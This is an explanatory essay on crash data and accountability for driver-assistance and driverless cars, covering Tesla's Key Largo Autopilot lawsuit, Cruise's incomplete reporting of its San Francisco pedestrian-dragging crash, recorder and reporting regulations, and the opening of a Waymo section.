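George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo on the night of 25 April 2019, with Autopilot steering. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car went straight across and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

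Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that reacting to a stop sign was his job. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

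McGee had a history of misusing Autopilot. In three months, the system recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention, many less than ten minutes apart. He often got round a strikeout by pulling over, putting the car in park and then back in drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

### The collision snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an Electrek article based on the trial transcripts and hostile to Tesla, reports that the snapshot from the Key Largo crash contained camera video, traffic from the car's internal network and event data recorder measurements. Tesla can use such a file to make an "augmented video" that marks what the software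 detected and the path it planned.

The car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, as is standard in Teslas. Unlinking removes a file from the computer's directory but leaves the contents in memory until something else overwrites them. Tesla therefore held the only copy that anyone could open in the normal way. Switching on the car's computer put the remains of the other copy at risk, because the computer might start a software update that could overwrite them.

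Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked Tesla for the crash data that May. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to put in a letter instead. Tesla sent call logs and a copy of the owner's manual. In June, Riso took the car's touchscreen computer and its Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day.

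The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives Tesla's explanation. The company's servers split each incoming snapshot into separate files and index them under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla said it had looked for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court it had nothing more to produce.

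That August, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. Their consultant was a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had suggested switching on the computer to see what it held, but he had refused because this could destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for a forensic copy, which reproduces every bit on the memory chip, including the space the computer treats as empty. In October 2024 he opened the copy and within minutes found the key data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

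The forensic copy also revealed the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. The plaintiffs could now ask for that file and check that they had received the right one. Tesla produced the file, and its server logs confirmed that the file had arrived minutes after the crash.

### What the snapshot showed

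The table lists distances from the recovered data and the court record, with the time left at 62 mph for each. The last column assumes hard braking on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier examples.

| Event | Distance from the crash | Time left | Impact speed if full braking had begun then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction visible to an attentive driver | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | Car stops |
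| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | Car stops |
| Augmented video marks a vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | 15 mph |
| Autopilot aborts and shows a visual alert | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | 25 mph |
| Augmented video marks a pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | 37 mph |

Whether a warning could have helped depends on the radar claim. If the car had sounded an alert at 350 feet and McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to brake, he would have stopped with about 10 metres to spare, although he was reaching for the floor and might well have taken longer. With an alert at 170 feet, he would still have hit the Tahoe at about 56 mph. However, a radar echo alone does not justify braking, because roads are lined with signs and parked cars that a passing car will never hit. The plaintiffs' own engineering expert, Alan Moore, never firmly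 concluded that the automatic brakes should have come on.

Tesla said that the brakes were designed to respond only to objects in the car's lane, and that the Tahoe was parked off the road. The augmented video weakens this defense because it shows the software planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Moore also found that the car's map data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", but Autopilot kept steering there.

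The same recording was also strong evidence against McGee. It showed that he had pressed the accelerator by up to 20 per cent, which is not enough to disengage Autopilot. Tesla argued that this had overridden the cruise control's braking, but the plaintiffs disputed which functions had remained active.

Tesla's post-trial *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) points out that McGee received one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. The timing makes this less persuasive. A visual alert telling him that the cruise control would not brake came 66 seconds before the crash, and the agreed facts include no further alert until Autopilot aborted. The audible alert must therefore have come more than a minute before impact, when the car was roughly a mile from the junction.

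### Mistake or concealment

Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden a recording that proved McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs believed Tesla had steered the police away from the snapshot and that someone had then tried to delete it from the server. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the snapshot.

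The plaintiffs asked Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. Courts usually reserve such penalties for a party that acted wilfully or in bad faith and damaged its opponent's case. In her sanctions order of April 2025, Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data. The plaintiffs also had three months left to prepare for trial with the full recording. Bloom instead ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and analysing the recording.

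Bloom had read the depositions, so her finding deserves more weight than either side's account. But she held only that the plaintiffs had not met a burden of proof she called "exceptionally high", not that Tesla had been candid. Smith's point about motive is also weaker than it sounds, because a recording that helps a manufacturer show that the driver was careless can also be evidence that the car was defective.

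In a different Florida case, a judge did find deliberate misconduct by Tesla. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) describes a suit over a 2021 crash near Coral Gables, in which Tesla's lawyers said they had handed over all the relevant test reports in 2023. In July 2025 Tesla produced 123,000 more pages of test documents. That October, Judge Michael Robinson ruled that Tesla had violated his court's orders "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* mistakenly attributes this ruling to the judge in the Key Largo case. Robinson's finding is a reason to trust Tesla's searches less, but it concerned other documents and doesn't show what happened to the snapshot.

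Even if Tesla made an honest mistake in its search, as it says, the arrangement still failed. The police and the family went without the recording for years, as they would have in a cover-up, because one company held both the accessible copy and the index needed to find it.

### The verdict

Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn of its risks. She reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not make him solely responsible, because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

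The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better, and made the car warn or brake. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features they wanted or could have avoided the crash at that speed. But after investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended limits on where such systems operate and better checks on drivers' attention, and Tesla never responded to those recommendations. Its manual told owners to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on roads like Card Sound Road.

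Causation was harder to prove. Drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign at that junction, and the plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have been distracted in any car. The strikeouts are the best evidence against Tesla on this point. Cummings thought that under rules Tesla introduced later, McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot on the day of the crash. Without Autopilot, he might still have dropped his phone, but he could not have looked at the floor for long without leaving his lane.

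In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33 per cent to Tesla. This division kept the driver from becoming a moral crumple zone that absorbed all the blame. The jury put the total harm at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million.

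In 2023 Tesla issued a recall after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA later opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, citing 20 crashes since then. The recall came before the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot, so NHTSA's review of many crashes led to a partial fix before the people hurt in this one had an explanation.

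### The appeal and the argument about innovation

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on Tesla's side. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation that Tesla owes. That would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If the cap were instead three times the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million, and the punitive damages would already be below it. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also claims the plaintiffs agreed to such a cap before the trial.

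Business groups filed briefs the same day. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A coalition including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group NetChoice argues that the jury judged a 2019 car by today's standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

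Tesla argued at length in its post-trial motion that large awards deter useful innovation, and the states and the business groups make the same argument. Almost any safety feature will embolden a few reckless drivers while it protects many careful ones. Suppose a feature prevents ten deaths for every one it contributes to. A net nine lives are saved, but the manufacturer has to pay for the one death and earns nothing directly from the ten it prevented. If the payments are large enough, the manufacturer may leave the feature out.

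This is a serious argument, but it applies poorly to the plaintiffs' main complaints. They objected to Tesla letting people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and to a lockout that McGee could reset by parking. Tesla could have corrected both and kept nearly all the benefit on highways, where it told owners to use the system.

The argument has more force against the $200 million. A common justification for damages that exceed the harm is that wrongdoers often pay nothing. If missing evidence defeats four out of five valid claims, a company that pays ordinary compensation on the fifth pays for only a fifth of the harm it causes. Nobody has measured how often missing crash data defeats a claim, and Bloom did not uphold the award on this ground. But a manufacturer that wants courts to limit damages to the actual harm would have a better case if victims could reliably get the data.

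Tesla's handling of the snapshot may also have increased the damages. Bloom ruled that this evidence could not support punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard it, and she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla calls this a prejudicial sideshow and wants a new trial because of it. Its motion quotes Cummings telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. Cummings was not on the jury, but if she is right, Tesla would have done much better to hand over the file in 2019.

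### A log that favoured Tesla

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. As in Key Largo, the car went straight on at a junction where the road ended. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer Tesla driver assistance system that also requires constant supervision.

The following Monday, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The NTSB confirmed this on 15 July in a preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Data recovered from the car showed the pedal at 100 per cent and a speed of more than 70 mph at the time of the crash, on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had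 charged the driver with manslaughter two weeks earlier, according to Covering Katy, a local news site.

The Associated Press (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame. That is a reasonable reading, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The log is strong evidence that the software did not set the car's speed of 70 mph. It shows how far the pedal moved but not why the driver pressed it. It also does not settle whether a car should accelerate to that speed towards the end of a residential street because the driver is pressing the pedal, a design question the Key Largo plaintiffs would recognise.

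Both drivers said they had been relying on Tesla's software, and both had a foot on the accelerator. The logs showed that McGee pressed the pedal by no more than 20 per cent and Autopilot kept steering towards the Tahoe, while the Texas driver pressed it fully and overrode the system. Without the logs, a jury might have blamed Tesla for the Texas crash, or accepted that McGee's car had detected nothing.

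Tesla publicised favourable data within days of the Texas crash, while the Key Largo plaintiffs waited years for theirs. Two crashes are too few to show that Tesla releases data selectively, and the company may have become better at finding its files since 2019. But a company that controls its logs can choose when to publish them, and outsiders have reason to doubt a favourable figure they cannot check. Elluswamy's post became much more convincing once the NTSB had reported the same thing. Independent access to the logs therefore helps manufacturers whose products worked properly, as well as people harmed by faulty ones.

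### Keeping the evidence

The insurer is often the first risk to the evidence, because it may write off a badly damaged car and dispose of it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep the car until somebody has worked out what happened. The Key Largo plaintiffs were lucky that the Highway Patrol still had the computers after five years.

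The next step is to copy the memory before anyone switches the computer on, preferably with both sides present. A checksum taken then would let either side show later that the file had not changed. Tamper-evident logs work on the same principle. Tesla could have avoided much of the dispute by making the car keep its own snapshot after a serious crash until an investigator had copied it. This would have used some storage space on a car that was unlikely to be driven again.

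Outsiders may find it harder to recover data from newer Teslas. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and that he could not extract the snapshot if the same accident happened today. Victims would then depend on Tesla's own search, unless the law gave them another way to obtain the data.

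## What must be recorded and reported: Cruise and the rules on crash data

Tesla told the Key Largo victims that it could not find a recording of their crash. Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had a full video of its most serious crash within hours and sent it to a federal regulator the same day. But its first written reports did not mention that the car had dragged a woman along the street. Cruise already had the recording, so a stricter recording rule would not have helped regulators, who needed the company to tell them what the video showed.

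Cruise (2024) later published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview any of the regulators.

### The crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco against the signal. She passed through a Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph. The impact carried her onto the Nissan's roof and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

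The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at that moment to avoid her. It started braking about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

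Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, but it concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The car drove on because its software misidentified where the impact had occurred. After a collision, the software selected either an emergency stop or pulling over, partly according to which side of the car had made contact. It determined this from its latest tracking data on nearby objects. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar sensors that the software relied on could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from registering this.

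One of the car's cameras filmed her legs the whole time, but the software did not track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

### What Cruise told officials

A contractor who reached the scene that night photographed a trail of blood on the road. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise engineer, Matt Wood, worked out from the car's data that it had moved one or two car lengths after the impact, and told colleagues he believed the woman had been underneath it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators later that morning.

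Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole crash and left out the Nissan, so they showed reporters a video that ended when the Cruise car reached the woman. Press officers also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" her. They kept saying this for hours after senior members of their team had learned it was false.

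Cruise planned to show officials the full 45-second video and answer their questions, but not to point out the dragging. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer thought the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". During the briefing, Wood's home internet connection faltered, so the officials did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

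Cruise next briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's permit to run driverless cars. DMV officials later said the video they saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full version, though some recalled connection problems. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer but could not determine which video he had played.

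The video did play properly that afternoon for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. One of them noticed the second movement and asked to see it again. An official then asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Cruise's approach could therefore inform officials, but only if the connection was good and one of them noticed the movement.

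NHTSA required a written narrative of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition, and wrote that there was nothing new. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

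Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Yet in November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

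These conclusions are hard to reconcile. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, but it published embarrassing evidence about both the briefings and the reports. A company planning to hide the dragging would also probably not have sent NHTSA the video first. On the other hand, companies rarely admit to criminal intent lightly, even to avoid a trial. No court tested the evidence, because there was no trial.

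### The suspension, the recall and the fines

On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided there was too little data to justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he had some reason to think it rare, because it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But the engineers already knew that a car could drive on with a person underneath. Cruise could at least have considered making its cars stay where they were after any collision, even though this would have blocked some lanes.

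The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the car's behaviour was a danger to the public and that Cruise's omission had hindered the department in judging that danger. The omission matters even if it was innocent, because for three weeks Cruise kept running cars with a fault that its main state regulator had not had a fair chance to assess.

Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. On 7 November it filed a recall of the collision software, which NHTSA says affected 950 vehicles. In its summary of the findings, Cruise reported that it had updated the software and that nine people, including leaders in its legal and government affairs teams, had left in December. The chief executive had already left. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

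The fines were small by comparison. In September 2024, NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. It also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise checked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, had already fined it $112,500. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

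Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than the $2.1 million in fines, which gives other companies a strong reason to be candid with a regulator that can take their cars off the road. A carmaker that sells its cars to the public has less to fear, because a million privately owned cars are harder to suspend.

### What the law requires a car to record

Cruise's engineers could reconstruct the crash because a driverless taxi records far more than an ordinary car. The legal minimum is much lower. The US federal regulation 49 CFR Part 563 sets standards for event data recorders but does not require carmakers to fit them. Still, NHTSA estimated that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one.

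The United Nations has a similar recorder standard, Regulation 160, which the European Union has made compulsory for new cars. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver stays ready to take over. It requires a DSSAD, the log of whether a person or the software was driving. China's national standard for such systems, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026 and requires more detail. The sampling rates in the table are for measurements before the crash, such as speed and braking.

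| Rule | What triggers a record | How much it covers | How often it samples | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, original version | Speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or an airbag or similar restraint fires | 5 seconds before the crash, for up to two events | Twice a second | The owner, and others with the owner's consent, a court order or another legal exception |
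| US Part 563, extended version | Same | 20 seconds before the crash, for up to two events | 10 times a second | Same |
| UN Regulation 160 | Similar change in speed, forwards or sideways; a restraint fires; or a pedestrian protection system, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates | 5 seconds before the crash, for at least two events | Twice a second | National law decides; EU law gives authorities anonymised data for accident research |
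| DSSAD under UN Regulation 157 | System switches on or off, asks for a takeover, begins an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision | One dated entry for each occurrence | No continuous sampling; times to the second | National law decides |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Changes in the system's status, collisions and situations with a risk of collision | Dated entries, plus a continuous record around a collision or near-collision | Depends on the measurement | Chinese law decides; the standard sets rules for reading the data |

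### Why the US recorder is getting a longer memory

The change from 5 seconds to 20 comes from a study that Virginia Tech researchers did for NHTSA. They found that the five seconds of data on older recorders missed the start of evasive steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of crashes at intersections and 88 per cent of crashes in which a car left the road.

The researchers then used recordings of everyday driving to work out how much time an investigator would need. Twenty seconds was enough to cover drivers' actions in 90 per cent of cases. Intersections account for much of that figure, because approaching and crossing one takes a long time. Without them, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) adopted the 20-second period and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 times a second. Together these changes increase the number of readings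 for each measurement from about

5 × 2 = 10 to 20 × 10 = 200.

The higher rate matters for fast systems. At 40 mph a car travels nearly 9 metres between readings taken twice a second, but less than 2 metres between readings taken 10 times a second. At the older rate, a driver could touch the brake and release it between two readings, and the data would not show it.

Carmakers originally had to comply from September 2027. They objected that recorders would need additional permanent memory, and larger capacitors to power them while they saved data after a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) therefore delayed the start by a year and phased in the requirement. It will apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

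Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected to the delay, saying that the change needs only minor software work and a little more memory. It also noted that full compliance will come more than a decade after Congress's deadline for the rule. NHTSA estimated that the delay would save the industry between $36 million and $90 million from 2027 to 2030. If Americans buy about 15 million new light vehicles a year, that is roughly $0.60 to $1.50 per vehicle, which seems a small price for better evidence. The industry's best argument is that, because Part 563 is voluntary, a carmaker that could not meet the deadline might disable its recorders, leaving investigators with no data.

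### What each record could have shown about Cruise

A collision with a pedestrian may not trigger a US recorder, because a person is so much lighter than a car. If a 1,700-kilogram car hits a 70-kilogram person and carries them along, the car loses about 4 per cent of its speed. To lose 8 km/h from the impact alone, it would have to be travelling at about

8 × (1,700 + 70) / 70 ≈ 200 km/h,

or 126 mph. Braking at the same moment makes a trigger more likely, but probably would not have been enough in the Cruise crash. Exponent reported a peak deceleration of 1.17 times the force of gravity. Even if that peak had lasted for the full 0.15 seconds, the car would have slowed by only

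1.17 × 9.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.7 metres per second,

or about 6 km/h. A recorder set to the legal threshold would not have stored the crash unless an airbag or similar restraint had fired.

Even with a more sensitive trigger, the recorder would have missed the dragging. Part 563 requires several seconds of data from before a crash but only a fraction of a second from after it, and the Cruise car began to move again 1.83 seconds after the impact. The new rule adds 15 seconds, all of them before the crash. From this data, an investigator could learn how fast the car had approached and when it had braked, but would have no reason to suspect that it had driven on.

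UN Regulation 160 partly addresses the problem of light impacts, because a pedestrian protection system can trigger the recorder. But the regulation does not require cars to have such a system, and without one, a light impact with a pedestrian can still go unrecorded.

A DSSAD would have been more useful. Regulation 157 did not apply to Cruise's city taxis, but a similar log would have shown that software was driving, had detected a collision and had then started a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A regulator reading the log would have known to ask why the car had moved after hitting someone, but would not have learned from it that the woman was underneath. Two Cruise employees recalled that Wood had told the DMV about a "minimal risk condition", the technical term for the safe stop the manoeuvre is meant to achieve. Quinn Emanuel rightly thought this description far too vague to put the officials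 on notice.

China's standard comes closest to explaining why the car drove on, because it also covers the car's surroundings and the operation of its automated system. Investigators could compare the software's data on nearby objects with what was really there. They would need a record that continued for nearly nine seconds after the impact to cover all of the dragging. They would also need some record of how the system reached its conclusions, as well as its measurements, to understand how the software briefly detected a leg but classified the collision as a side impact.

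California already had a stricter rule for driverless cars. Its Vehicle Code requires them to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision with a vehicle, an object or a person, and to keep it for three years. The rule applies however slight the impact, so it covers a collision with a light pedestrian. But this minimum also ends at the collision, seemingly because lawmakers assumed that the important decisions come before a crash, as they usually do with human drivers. An automated car still has to decide after a crash whether to stay where it is, so regulators should require it to keep recording until it has come to rest and somebody has taken charge of it.

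### The duty to report

A recorder is of little use to a regulator that does not know about the crash. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or level 2 driver assistance was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include collisions with pedestrians, even those too light to trigger a recorder.

When Cruise filed its reports, companies had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten days. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, dropping the update and giving companies five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

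A company can write a better report in five days, since it may not know much on the first morning. But more time would not have solved the problem at Cruise, where more than 100 people knew about the dragging before the paralegal filed the first report. The ten-day report left it out too. Quinn Emanuel proposed a more practical remedy, which was to have a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every report, along with a regulatory lawyer. An engineer who had seen the data would probably have noticed that the narrative ended too soon.

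California's rules also had a gap. The DMV had a collision report form with space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded that it applied only to cars on a testing permit. The car in the crash was running under a deployment permit, which a company gets once the DMV considers its cars ready for the public. By Cruise's interpretation, a company could tell the DMV less about its crashes once it had moved beyond testing. Cruise had charged for driverless rides for little more than a year, so it did not have the long safety record that might justify reporting less.

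Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies less on the company's account. It provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, with powers to enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information. Like air accident investigators, they are to identify causes without assigning blame. In San Francisco, an inspector with these powers could have collected the car's data directly instead of relying on a video played over Wood's internet connection.

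The Act also makes it a crime for a company responsible for an automated vehicle to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. The penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The British government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so its inspectors have not yet shown how well the system works.

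A new UN regulation on automated driving systems would extend reporting duties to many more countries. The draft covers much more than motorway lane-keeping and would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, monitor their vehicles on the road and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which planned to vote on it that June. Under the governing treaty, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a regulation's adoption, so the new regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations of this kind, so the regulation would not bind American robotaxi companies at home.

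### Privacy

A longer recording reveals more about the driver. One anonymous commenter told NHTSA that recorders collect sensitive data about speed, braking and seat belt use, and asked for clear limits on who could obtain it. An insurer might use the data to refuse a claim, or a former spouse might want it for a court case.

The privacy objection to event data recorders is fairly weak. A recorder continually overwrites its data unless there is a crash, and twenty seconds of speed and braking data reveal little about a person's life. Part 563 does not require recorders to store sound, pictures or the car's location, and the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee.

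Privacy is a bigger concern with driverless taxis, whose cameras film passengers and passers-by, but it can also become a convenient reason to withhold evidence. Employees recalled that Vogt wanted to show reporters only the four seconds in which the Nissan hit the woman, to avoid showing her injuries. That was a decent reason not to broadcast the rest of the video, but it did not justify telling reporters that the car had stopped at once. Cruise could have described the dragging without showing the video.

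The European approach of anonymising crash data goes too far for some purposes. It helps researchers find patterns across thousands of crashes, but an injured person needs the data from one particular car. Better security involves a similar trade-off. A vehicle technology group at IEEE, an engineering association, warned NHTSA that outsiders could plug into a car and copy or delete its crash data. It proposed encrypted digital keys for the owner and anyone with a legal right of access. The keys would protect the evidence from tampering, but if the manufacturer controlled them, victims could face the same difficulty as the Key Largo plaintiffs.

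### Trade secrets

Companies also argue that crash data can reveal how their software works. A rival could learn a good deal from which objects a car detects, at what distance and how it responds. Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis for this reason, including most of the description of how the software detected a collision. Readers can learn that the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, but they cannot check Exponent's reasoning. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee the data was complete.

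The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notices another kind of omission in Quinn Emanuel's report, which quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at GM, also the law firm's client. This is a limit of any investigation in which the company pays the investigator and decides what to ask, not a result of commercial secrecy.

A regulator can protect real secrets by reading the full data in confidence and publishing its conclusions. NHTSA already has a procedure for confidential business information, but companies can overuse it. In 2025 Tesla marked the narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not what the car had done. The thresholds in a collision detector may be a trade secret, but the fact that a car hit someone and then drove on is not, because anyone on the pavement could have seen it.

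### Self-incrimination

A prosecutor may later use a crash report against the company that wrote it. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has long held that companies do not have this right. Cruise therefore could not have refused to report the crash on that ground. An engineer could still refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them.

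States already require something similar of human drivers, who must stop and identify themselves after a crash, as the Nissan's driver failed to do. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld such a law against the objection that it forced drivers to incriminate themselves. That law required only a name and address, so the case does not settle how much a person must explain. But a company that puts driverless cars on public roads has accepted closer regulation than an ordinary motorist, and it is reasonable to ask the company for a fuller account.

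A more practical worry is that people who fear punishment will disclose less, which is why aviation uses blame-free investigations. The Cruise case gives companies some reason to cooperate, since prosecutors took into account that Cruise had published its internal investigation, made witnesses available and shared some privileged documents. A full report on 3 October would have been embarrassing, but the dragging was already on a video that NHTSA had received, and Cruise's criminal offence was failing to describe it.

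## The Waymo collision in Santa Monica: judging a split-second decision

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The company contacted NHTSA the same day and published its own account within a week, whereas Cruise had left the worst part of its San Francisco crash out of its first reports. The main dispute is over how well the Waymo car drove. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit the child more than twice as fast. To check this claim, engineers have to simulate a hypothetical human driver, and the result depends on what they assume about that driver.

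### What happened on 24th Street

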